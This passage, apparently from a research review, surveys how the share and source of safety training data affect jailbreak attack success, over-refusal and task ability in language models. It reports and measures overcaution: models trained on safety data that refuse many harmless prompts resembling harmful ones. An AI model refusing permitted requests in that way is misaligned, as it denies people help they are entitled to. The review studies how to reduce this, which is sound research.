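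DataRx picks requests where the dataset's answer is a much firmer refusal than the model's own. It measures this inside the model. Let $h^l(d)$ be the model's activation at layer $l$ after reading a request and answer $d$. Let $C_r^l$ be the average activation over 100 harmful requests with refusals, and $C_c^l$ the average over 100 with compliant answers. The refusal score is

$$s^l(d)=\cos\big(h^l(d),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(h^l(d),C_c^l\big).$$

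The method averages this score over all layers, subtracts the value for the model's own answer from the value for the dataset's answer, and keeps the examples with the largest difference. It considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, and this restriction probably matters more than the ranking. A simpler method, which kept only refusals and balanced them across types of harm, cut Llama 3's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2% to 27.9%. That is about two thirds of DataRx's improvement.

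Selected examples can also work much worse than random ones. Llama 3 had an attack success rate of 53.7% when trained on the longest Aegis answers, compared with 7.5% when trained on random ones. With fewer than 100 safety examples, their share of the mix alone is a very weak guide to how safe the model will be.

Roughly, adding more of a dataset pulls the model towards the behaviour in that dataset. If a model complies with 6% of harmful requests and a dataset teaches it to comply with 40%, the best share for that dataset is zero. The same dataset could slightly help a model that complies with 45%. The BeaverTails results in *GR-SAP* are consistent with this, since the dataset made three models much worse and Mistral slightly better. In the DataRx tests, however, it made Mistral worse. An answer can also be labelled "safe" without being a refusal, and many such answers may teach a model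 to engage with requests it used to decline.

The right share also depends on how much the task training damages safety. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, all three models lost much more safety on most tasks. A share that repairs the damage at a low learning rate may be too small at a high one.

In tests on models trained on GSM8K, increasing the share of BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A small share of Aegis data sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. Over-refusal generally increased as attack success fell.

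### Does general data prevent the damage?

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) held the safety data fixed at 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and increased the general data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples, which lowered the safety share from 50% to 17%. More general data preserved more ability but reduced the gain in safety. The total training data also tripled, so the result doesn't separate the effect of a smaller safety share from that of more general training.

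The results also depended on the choice of general data. Combining the safety set with LIMA gave the largest safety gain and the largest loss of ability, while combining it with OpenOrca gave the smallest gain and the smallest loss.

Adding general data also helped surprisingly little. The table compares training on the safety data alone with training on a mix that adds 12,000 OpenOrca examples. Each cell gives attack success on WildJailbreak (lower is better), then accuracy on MATH-500 (higher is better), both in percent.

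| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.1 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 45.8 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.1 / 60.4 | 0.1 / 32.6 |
| All parameters, 25% safety data | 16.3 / 61.4 | 15.3 / 42.0 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 / 70.2 | 0.5 / 45.6 |

On Qwen, adding general data recovered one of the 11 points lost in mathematics but lowered safety by 16 points. LoRA with safety data alone did better than the mix in both mathematics and safety, and Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA can make general data unnecessary.

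That conclusion doesn't extend to over-refusal, which these benchmarks don't measure directly. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* also used LoRA and safety data alone, and its models refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts and kept those that sometimes but not always got a harmful answer. They trained each model on the hardest half of these, about 1,200 prompts, paired with the model's own safe answers. In a second version, they alternated the same prompts with an equal number of harmless lookalikes that the model had answered helpfully. All figures are percentages.

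| Model and training data | Attack success | Refusal of lookalikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Hard jailbreaks only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Hard jailbreaks and lookalikes, 1:1 | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random jailbreaks and lookalikes, 1:1 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Hard jailbreaks only | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
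| Hard jailbreaks and lookalikes, 1:1 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| Random jailbreaks and lookalikes, 1:1 | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

Training on harmless lookalikes undid part of the over-refusal but made the models modestly less safe, and both still refused far more lookalikes than before training. Training on harder jailbreaks had a similar effect to adding more safety data, with fewer successful attacks and more refusals of lookalikes. Every mixed run used one lookalike per jailbreak, so it remains unclear whether two would have been better.

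### How many harmless lookalikes?

Li and colleagues varied this ratio, starting from a Llama 3.1 model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They chose safety prompts from a larger dataset to cover as many kinds of risk as possible. To make the lookalikes, they had Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite harmless prompts until a safety classifier flagged them but Gemini, used separately as a judge, still rated them harmless.

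With safety data alone, the share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, and then only to 0.70% with 1,800. Adding 1,200 lookalikes to 1,200 safety examples cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%. This equal mix was the final choice, but nearby mixes did about as well. The over-refusal test had 500 prompts, so the difference between 1.4% and the 1.2% of a nearby mix is a single prompt.

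The test prompts also came from the same sources as the training prompts, which made the results look too good. On five outside benchmarks, the model trained on the equal mix refused an average of 27.7% of harmless prompts. The comparison below uses outside benchmarks for both measures.

| Training data | Unsafe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 safety examples | 2.1% | 56.5% |
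| 1,200 safety examples, 1,200 lookalikes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| 2,400 lookalikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 examples of both kinds | 10.8% | 28.5% |

The first three rows keep the total fixed, so they show the effect of the ratio clearly. They also help explain the early limit of 2,000 examples, because Bianchi and colleagues' data had no lookalikes to offset the refusals.

Lookalikes, the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, also need to cover the right topics. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* fixed most of its model's over-refusal by restoring the share of general data, but the model still refused some questions about helping a friend in crisis. Repeating examples of good answers to such questions solved this. The form of the safe answers matters too, even as the dataset grows. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on explanations of why a request is harmful, without an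 explicit refusal, led to the fewest false refusals with both 256 and 2,048 safety examples.

### Safety data that also teach the task

Safety data can take up much more of the mix if they also teach the task. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, trained models to answer patients' questions. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote risky answers from an online consultation service, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the results. To find more good examples among 25,000 unreviewed candidates, the method solves two problems, one inside the other:

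$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(\theta^*(\omega);z_i^{\text{safe}}\big),\qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_\theta\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_j).$$

The inner problem is to train a model on $N$ candidates $z_j$ with weights $\sigma_j$. The outer problem is to adjust those weights, through the parameters $\omega$, to lower the trained model's loss on $M$ reviewed examples. Solving this exactly would take a lot of compute, so the algorithm trains mostly on reviewed data and shifts weight towards candidates to which the model then assigns high probability. A penalty keeps the weights from concentrating on a few examples. On another dataset, the penalty raised the effective sample size from 21% to 78% of the actual number of examples.

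Shi and colleagues kept the best 80% of the candidates and combined them with the reviewed data. They then mixed this safety set with 50,000 unscreened medical answers in varying proportions, keeping the number of training steps fixed.

| Safety share | Llama 3.1: medical score | Llama 3.1: safe answers | Qwen3: medical score | Qwen3: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
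| 25% | 20.5 | 42.7% | 33.9 | 71.9% |
| 50% | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| 75% | 20.1 | 64.2% | 33.2 | 82.6% |
| 100% | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

Medical ability was highest when safety data made up 50% of the mix, but the differences are small and come from one random seed. When trained on safety data alone, both models scored within half a point of the version trained only on unscreened answers. A set of blunt refusals could not replace medical training in this way. The safety gains may look larger than they would on another benchmark, because the rewriting followed the same five risk categories as the safety benchmark.

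### What developers report using

The shares of safety data that developers report are often far smaller than those used in experiments. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists 80 million safety tokens in the main fine-tuning stage of a Korean model, or 0.14% of roughly 60 billion. The prompts include harmful requests, harmless requests on sensitive topics and requests likely to trigger over-refusal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 4,000 safety examples, with prompts from four public datasets. Its training also used 822,000 examples of conversational tool use and about 791,000 of instruction following, so safety data made up less than 0.25% of the mix even before counting mathematics and code. The 4,000 examples came from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose developers wrapped unsafe prompts in safety instructions and filtered the answers with a classifier.

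A tiny share can still be a lot of data. If a safety example averages 500 tokens, 80 million tokens make up 160,000 examples, many times more than in most of the experiments above.

Research mixes are usually much smaller and richer in safety data. For example, Zhao and colleagues use 10,000 examples, half of them safety data. The safety half has about 3,300 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,700 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The general half has about 1,600 each from Alpaca and UltraChat, 1,100 from Dolly and 600 from GSM8K.

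### Why would more safety data make a model less safe?

Harmful answers on Llama 3 rose from 0.86 to 8.07 with more safety examples, so the examples must do more than provide information about safe behaviour. If that were their only effect, adding more would reduce harmful answers until the gains levelled off. The rise is also too large to dismiss easily as noise, since the researchers ran each experiment three times.

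*GR-SAP* includes a theoretical bound on the loss of safety, and the bound doesn't predict the rise either. With a safety share of $r$, it has the form

$$\text{loss of safety}\le\frac{c}{\lambda}+\text{mismatch},\qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{1-r},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the mismatch compares the self-generated data with the original safety data. The mismatch doesn't depend on $r$. Going from 10% to 30% raises $\lambda$ from 0.11 to 0.43 and cuts the first term by about three quarters. An upper limit can fall while the true value rises, so the experiment doesn't disprove the bound, but a developer who followed it would always choose more safety data.

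The bound of Ben-David and colleagues for several sources fails differently. If the total number of examples is fixed and all count equally, its sampling term stays constant and its bias term is the average of the two sources' distances from the target, weighted by their shares. The bound is therefore linear in the safety share and lowest at 0% or 100%. Their other bound, which uses the distance from the target to the mixture as a whole, can be lowest in between.

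For the curve to turn, something besides the amount of safety data has to change. One possibility is that revised refusals, which produced most of the safety improvement for Llama 3, run short. Suppose 12,000 requests survive the filters and 5% of the answers need revision, giving 600 revised refusals. A 10% share of the GSM8K mix is 717 examples, half of which can be revised refusals. A 30% share is 2,150 examples, and only 28% of them can be. The rest would be the model's unrevised answers, which barely improved safety on their own and may include harmful answers the classifier missed. Raising the share while keeping the proportion of revised refusals constant would test this explanation.

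Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a large amount of narrow safety data makes a model overfit to the risks the data covers. Neither paper tests its explanation.

In some experiments, safety doesn't decline even when the share of safety data is very high. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, larger shares made Mistral and Qwen models safer, and had an even greater effect on how much of that safety survived later fine-tuning. At very high shares, safety before the later fine-tuning stopped improving and the models became less useful. The tests used AdvBench, whose requests are easier to refuse than the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, so they may have missed a decline in safety against harder attacks.

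## Can small training runs predict the best mixture?

A developer who cannot calculate weights from a bound can train on a few small mixtures, fit a formula to the results and use the formula to predict the best mixture. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, by Li, Liu and Xing, applies this method to mixtures of task types, such as mathematics and code. For three task types, the method takes 13 training runs, each on 1.5 to 3.3 million tokens.

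### Thirteen runs and a formula

The formula predicts the loss for domain $i$, which supplies $N_i$ of the $N$ training tokens. Tokens from other domains may help too, so Li, Liu and Xing count them as $k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}$ additional tokens from domain $i$. The loss is then

$$L_i = C_i\left(N_i+k_i(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i}+E_i.$$

Here $E_i$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, while $C_i$ and $\beta_i$ determine how much the loss falls and how quickly.

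The first run uses 660,000 tokens from each domain. For each domain, four more runs use a third, half, double or triple that amount and keep the other domains fixed. A fitting routine then finds the five parameters for each domain, with the constraint that other domains' tokens never count for more than their actual number. Finally, an optimiser finds the shares that minimise the sum of the predicted losses for the full data budget. The sum is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

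For Llama-3.2-3B, the fit gave these values:

| Parameter | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 1.1562 | 0.7512 | 0.9820 |
| $k$ | 0.1948 | 0.0401 | 0.1235 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.5288 | 0.4467 | 0.5235 |
| $\beta$ | 0.0510 | 0.0430 | 0.0439 |
| $E$ | 1.0967 | 1.4934 | 1.2679 |

The paper gives no unit for $N$, but the first run reveals it. Each domain has 0.66 million tokens of its own and 1.32 million from the other two. Counting in millions, the instruction-following curve gives

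$$1.1562\left(0.66+0.1948\times1.32^{0.5288}\right)^{-0.051}+1.0967\approx 2.26.$$

The other two curves also give 2.26, as they should if all three describe the overall perplexity of the same run. With raw token counts, the three curves give 1.68, 1.92 and 1.81, and the 1.32 million other tokens would be equivalent to only 336 tokens of instruction data. So the sizes must be in millions or a similar unit. The fitted quantity also seems to be overall perplexity, although the text defines it as each domain's own loss.

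The fit has two weaknesses. First, the curves predict an overall perplexity of about 2.2 for a training set of 5 million tokens, but the measured value was 2.52. This error may do little harm, because only the slopes affect the choice of weights. Second, all five runs behind a domain's curve contain the same amount of other data. The runs show how much that amount helps, but many pairs of $k$ and $\alpha$ would fit them equally well, so they cannot show how the benefit grows with a larger budget.

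The calculated weights still worked well. Li, Liu and Xing tested them on four models with budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens, against a grid of 21 mixtures. Overall perplexity averaged 0.66% higher than with the best grid mixture. The abstract describes 0.66% as the gap for individual domains, but the paper's tables show a gap of about 1.9% for those. The comparison by domain is harsher because the best result for each domain usually came from a mixture dominated by that domain.

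The best weights changed with the data budget, but they changed less as the budget grew. The change is small for Llama-3.2-3B. Solving the formula with the parameters above gives mathematics 27% of a 5-million-token budget and 25% of a 200-million-token budget.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed this approach for pretraining, where the domains are sources such as web pages, books and code. *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods. DoReMi trains a small model, gives more weight to domains where its loss is furthest above a reference model's, and uses the average weights to train a larger model. Data mixing laws fit each domain's loss as an exponential function of the weights. RegMix trained 512 models of a million parameters each on different mixtures and fitted a regression to the results. Results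 from 2026 differ on how reliable such predictions are. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) fitted a simple quadratic formula to RegMix's small runs, and it ranked 94% of pairs of mixtures correctly for models with a billion parameters. But when Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, RegMix and data mixing laws gave a perplexity of about 4.5, worse than the 4.13 from weighting every domain equally. *FastMix* (2026) cuts the search for a mixture from hundreds of GPU-hours to nearly one, and *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes RegMix-D, which learns weights that change during training.

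Li, Liu and Xing doubt that mixture weights found with a small model suit fine-tuning a larger one, because the two may have had different pretraining data. Their small runs therefore use the larger model itself, with less data.

### Predicting a mixture from unmixed runs

The scaling law of Jain and colleagues needs no mixed runs, and it is the closest link between the bounds and curve fitting. It covers a target set and one other source, which they call surrogate data. Training minimises $(1-w)\hat L_T+w\hat L_S$ plus an optional penalty on the parameters, where $\hat L_T$ and $\hat L_S$ are the average losses on the target and surrogate examples, and $w$ is the weight on the surrogate data. Ben-David and colleagues use the same kind of weighted loss.

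Let $R_T$ be the excess error on the target (the error above the lowest possible) after training on the target data alone, and $R_S$ the excess error after training on the surrogate data alone. Let $B$ be the part of $R_S$ that would remain with unlimited surrogate data. The law predicts that the mixture's excess error is about

$$w^2B+\left[w^2(R_S-B)^{1/\beta}+(1-w)^2R_T^{1/\beta}\right]^{\beta},$$

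where $\beta$ describes how fast error falls with more data. At $\beta=1$ this is the formula for the Gaussian problem that Jain and colleagues solve exactly.

Suppose $R_T$ is 0.10, $R_S$ is 0.12 and $B$ is 0.08. The surrogate data are worse than the target data, and two thirds of their error would remain however much surrogate data we added. With $\beta=1$, the best surrogate weight is still 0.45, and it lowers the excess error to 0.055. With $\beta=0.5$, the best weight is 0.49, but the error falls only to 0.074.

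To fit the law, a developer trains on target data alone and on surrogate data alone, each at several sizes, then extends both error curves. Jain and colleagues compared the law's predictions with results from real mixtures for film reviews, cancer patients' outcomes and images, averaging ten runs each time. The law generally predicted the error well as the weight changed, even for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two image collections with no pictures or classes in common.

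A very large surrogate set acts as a fixed penalty that pulls the model towards the surrogate solution, so even distant data can help, much as in Stein's paradox. Jain and colleagues argue that bounds like those of Ben-David and colleagues miss part of this benefit and are too imprecise to justify the law.

The law is appealing for safety data mainly because $B$ replaces the distance between distributions, which nobody has measured for a safety dataset. Estimating $B$ requires only training runs on the source and a test on the target. But the law covers a single surrogate source and assumes that both error curves have the same exponent, which is often only roughly true. Fitting it also requires a trusted target set large enough to train on at several sizes, and a few hundred checked answers may not be enough.

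### What does a low loss reward?

The methods that minimise validation loss are unreliable when the domains are sources of safety answers, because a model already assigns high probability to what it would write itself. Lee and colleagues measured perplexities for Qwen3-1.7B of 1.55 on its own safety answers and 7.35 on STAR-1's, which correspond to losses of 0.44 and 2.00 nats per token. If a developer tests each mixture on held-out examples from that same mixture, one with 90% of its tokens from the model's own answers has a loss of 0.59 nats per token before training, and one with 10% has a loss of 1.84. The mostly self-generated mixture therefore starts with about a third of the other's loss, however safe or unsafe the answers are.

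Using one validation set for every mixture removes this advantage, but training data still has an advantage if it shares an author with the reference answers. In the medical data of Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had revised the approved answers and 20,000 of the 25,000 candidates, while the other 5,000 were risky originals. A method could therefore have picked out the safer examples just by recognising GPT-5.6 Sol's style.

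The optimiser of Li, Liu and Xing could err in the opposite direction. It gives weight to domains where more data would reduce the loss most, and the loss on a model's own answers has little room to fall. If each source had its own validation set, the method might give most of the weight to human-written or third-party answers simply because they are unfamiliar to the model, and those weights would be no better as a guide to safety.

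In results for whole collections of fine-tuning data, loss and safety did not always improve together. With the Orca collection, the calculated weights gave Llama-3.1-70B its lowest average perplexity, 1.643 compared with 1.668 for the original weights, but reduced its safety score from 51.1 to 44.3 (higher is better). Li, Liu and Xing attribute this to a validation set that did not resemble the tests. With Tulu 3, a much larger share of safety data raised the safety score from 47.4 to 52.7, but perplexity on held-out safety answers got slightly worse. The safety score combines tests for toxic language and common misconceptions, so it is weak evidence of how a model handles harmful requests.

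*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tested whether perplexity predicts how much safety a model loses in later fine-tuning. It trained base models on several kinds of safe answer and measured the perplexity of the trained models' responses under the starting model. Within each pairing of model and dataset, lower perplexity was associated with better safety retention, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67. Across all pairings, the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variance. Below a perplexity of about 3, where many self-generated answers lie, further reductions did not improve retention proportionally.

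Perplexity also predicted immediate safety poorly. Of nine kinds of answer tried on Qwen2.5-7B, the one with the highest perplexity, 8.5, gave the third-lowest rate of harmful responses, 31%, while another with a perplexity of 2.3 gave a rate of 64%. The paper recommends perplexity only as a quick screening measure.

### Noisy and uneven curves

Fitting attack success directly avoids the problem with loss, but attack success is much noisier. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same model on the same data with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the five resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful requests. Random variation in the sampled answers alone would usually produce a spread of less than five points, so the training seed probably mattered too.

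A single seed can also reverse a comparison. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports harmful scores, where lower is better, for two defences against harmful fine-tuning. One scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 on three seeds, and the other scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6. On the first seed alone, the defence with the worse average would have looked better. But seeds do not always matter this much. In *DACE* (2026), the standard deviation of attack success on a set of jailbreaks was only 0.7 points for one method and 1.6 for another.

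A test with too few prompts can hide even large effects. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that two training runs of the same configuration had refusal rates 20 percentage points apart. The test had only ten prompts, so the gap amounted to two responses.

A fitted formula also assumes that results change smoothly with the mixture. Zhang and colleagues and *GR-SAP* both found cases where attack success fell and then rose again as the share of safety data grew. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* varied its mix step by step and found that over-refusal fell over most of the range, then rose. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on acceptable research data made models mishandle private information. Adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples did not steadily reduce the problem, which remained severe even when safety examples outnumbered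 the research data four to one. A quadratic can fit one gradual reversal, but Mao and Du warn that it may be too simple if the results have thresholds or strong local irregularities.

### A test for three sources

A useful experiment would start with one set of prompts, including harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and collect an answer to each from the model itself, a person and another model. The same judge would check all the answers. If an answer failed, the researchers would ask the same source for another, because dropping prompts with failed answers would leave mainly easy ones.

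To build a mixture, researchers would assign each prompt one of its three answers (self-generated, human-written or other-model) at random, in the chosen proportions. Every mixture would then have the same prompts, the same number of examples and the same share of safety data. Averaging the loss within each answer before averaging across answers would stop long answers from counting more than short ones.

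Ten mixtures would be enough to fit a quadratic and check it:

| Number of mixtures | Shares of the three sources | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% from one source | Fit |
| 3 | 50% from each of two sources | Fit |
| 1 | A third from each source | Check |
| 3 | Two thirds from one source, a sixth from each of the others | Check |

Mao and Du found that the most informative mixtures for such a formula mostly give each source a share of 0, 50% or 100%. For shares $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the formula has six coefficients:

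$$\hat y=b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3+b_{12}x_1x_2+b_{13}x_1x_3+b_{23}x_2x_3.$$

The first three are the results for each source alone, and the rest show whether two sources do better together than the average of their separate results. Suppose attack success is 14% with self-generated answers, 20% with human-written ones and 12% with half of each. The average of the separate results is 17%, so $b_{12}=4\times(12-17)=-20$. The formula then predicts that attack success is lowest, at about 11.6%, when 65% of the answers are self-generated. The four mixtures kept for checking would show whether predictions like this hold.

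Attack success, over-refusal and reasoning each need a separate fit, because they may favour different mixtures. Li and colleagues measured unsafe answers and over-refusal separately for 15 combinations of safety prompts and lookalikes. A developer could use these fits to choose the mixture with the lowest attack success among those that keep over-refusal and lost reasoning below set limits. The safety tests should include several benchmarks and judges, because *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could appear to improve or damage safety depending on the benchmark and judge.

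The number of seeds needed depends on how much results vary between seeds. With five seeds per mixture and a standard deviation of one point between seeds, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about two points between two mixtures. With the largest variation that Fraser and colleagues found, it could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. Ten mixtures with five seeds each require 50 runs. One ThinkSafe training run on Qwen3-0.6B took 2.6 hours, so 50 runs would take about 130 hours. Human-written answers to every prompt could easily cost more than this training.

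Fraser and colleagues have already run a small part of this experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on either human-written answers to ordinary questions or its own answers to the same questions, with five seeds each. The model fulfilled far fewer harmful requests after training on its own answers than after training on the human-written ones. Schaffelder and Gatt used questions from the same dataset and found the opposite for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model under jailbreaks. Even when each source is used alone, then, which one is safer can depend on the model and the attack.

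The same runs would test the bounds. Before training, experts would grade a sample of each source's answers for helpfulness and for compliance with the approved policy. These grades would provide the values for the gaps in Theorem 4 of Ben-David and colleagues. When every mixture has the same number of examples and all examples count equally, the bound is again linear in the shares, so it always ranks a single source first. If a half-and-half mixture clearly beat each of its two sources alone, that ranking would be wrong. The researchers could also measure how well the bound orders all ten mixtures. With only ten, however, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

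Applying the best mixture for a small model to a large one would be risky because self-generated data change with the model. A dataset with 65% weight on a small model's own answers differs from one with 65% weight on a large model's. This problem does not arise in pretraining, where web pages and code stay the same whichever model trains on them. Short runs on the model the developer plans to release avoid the problem, but they don't show whether the best mixture changes with more data.
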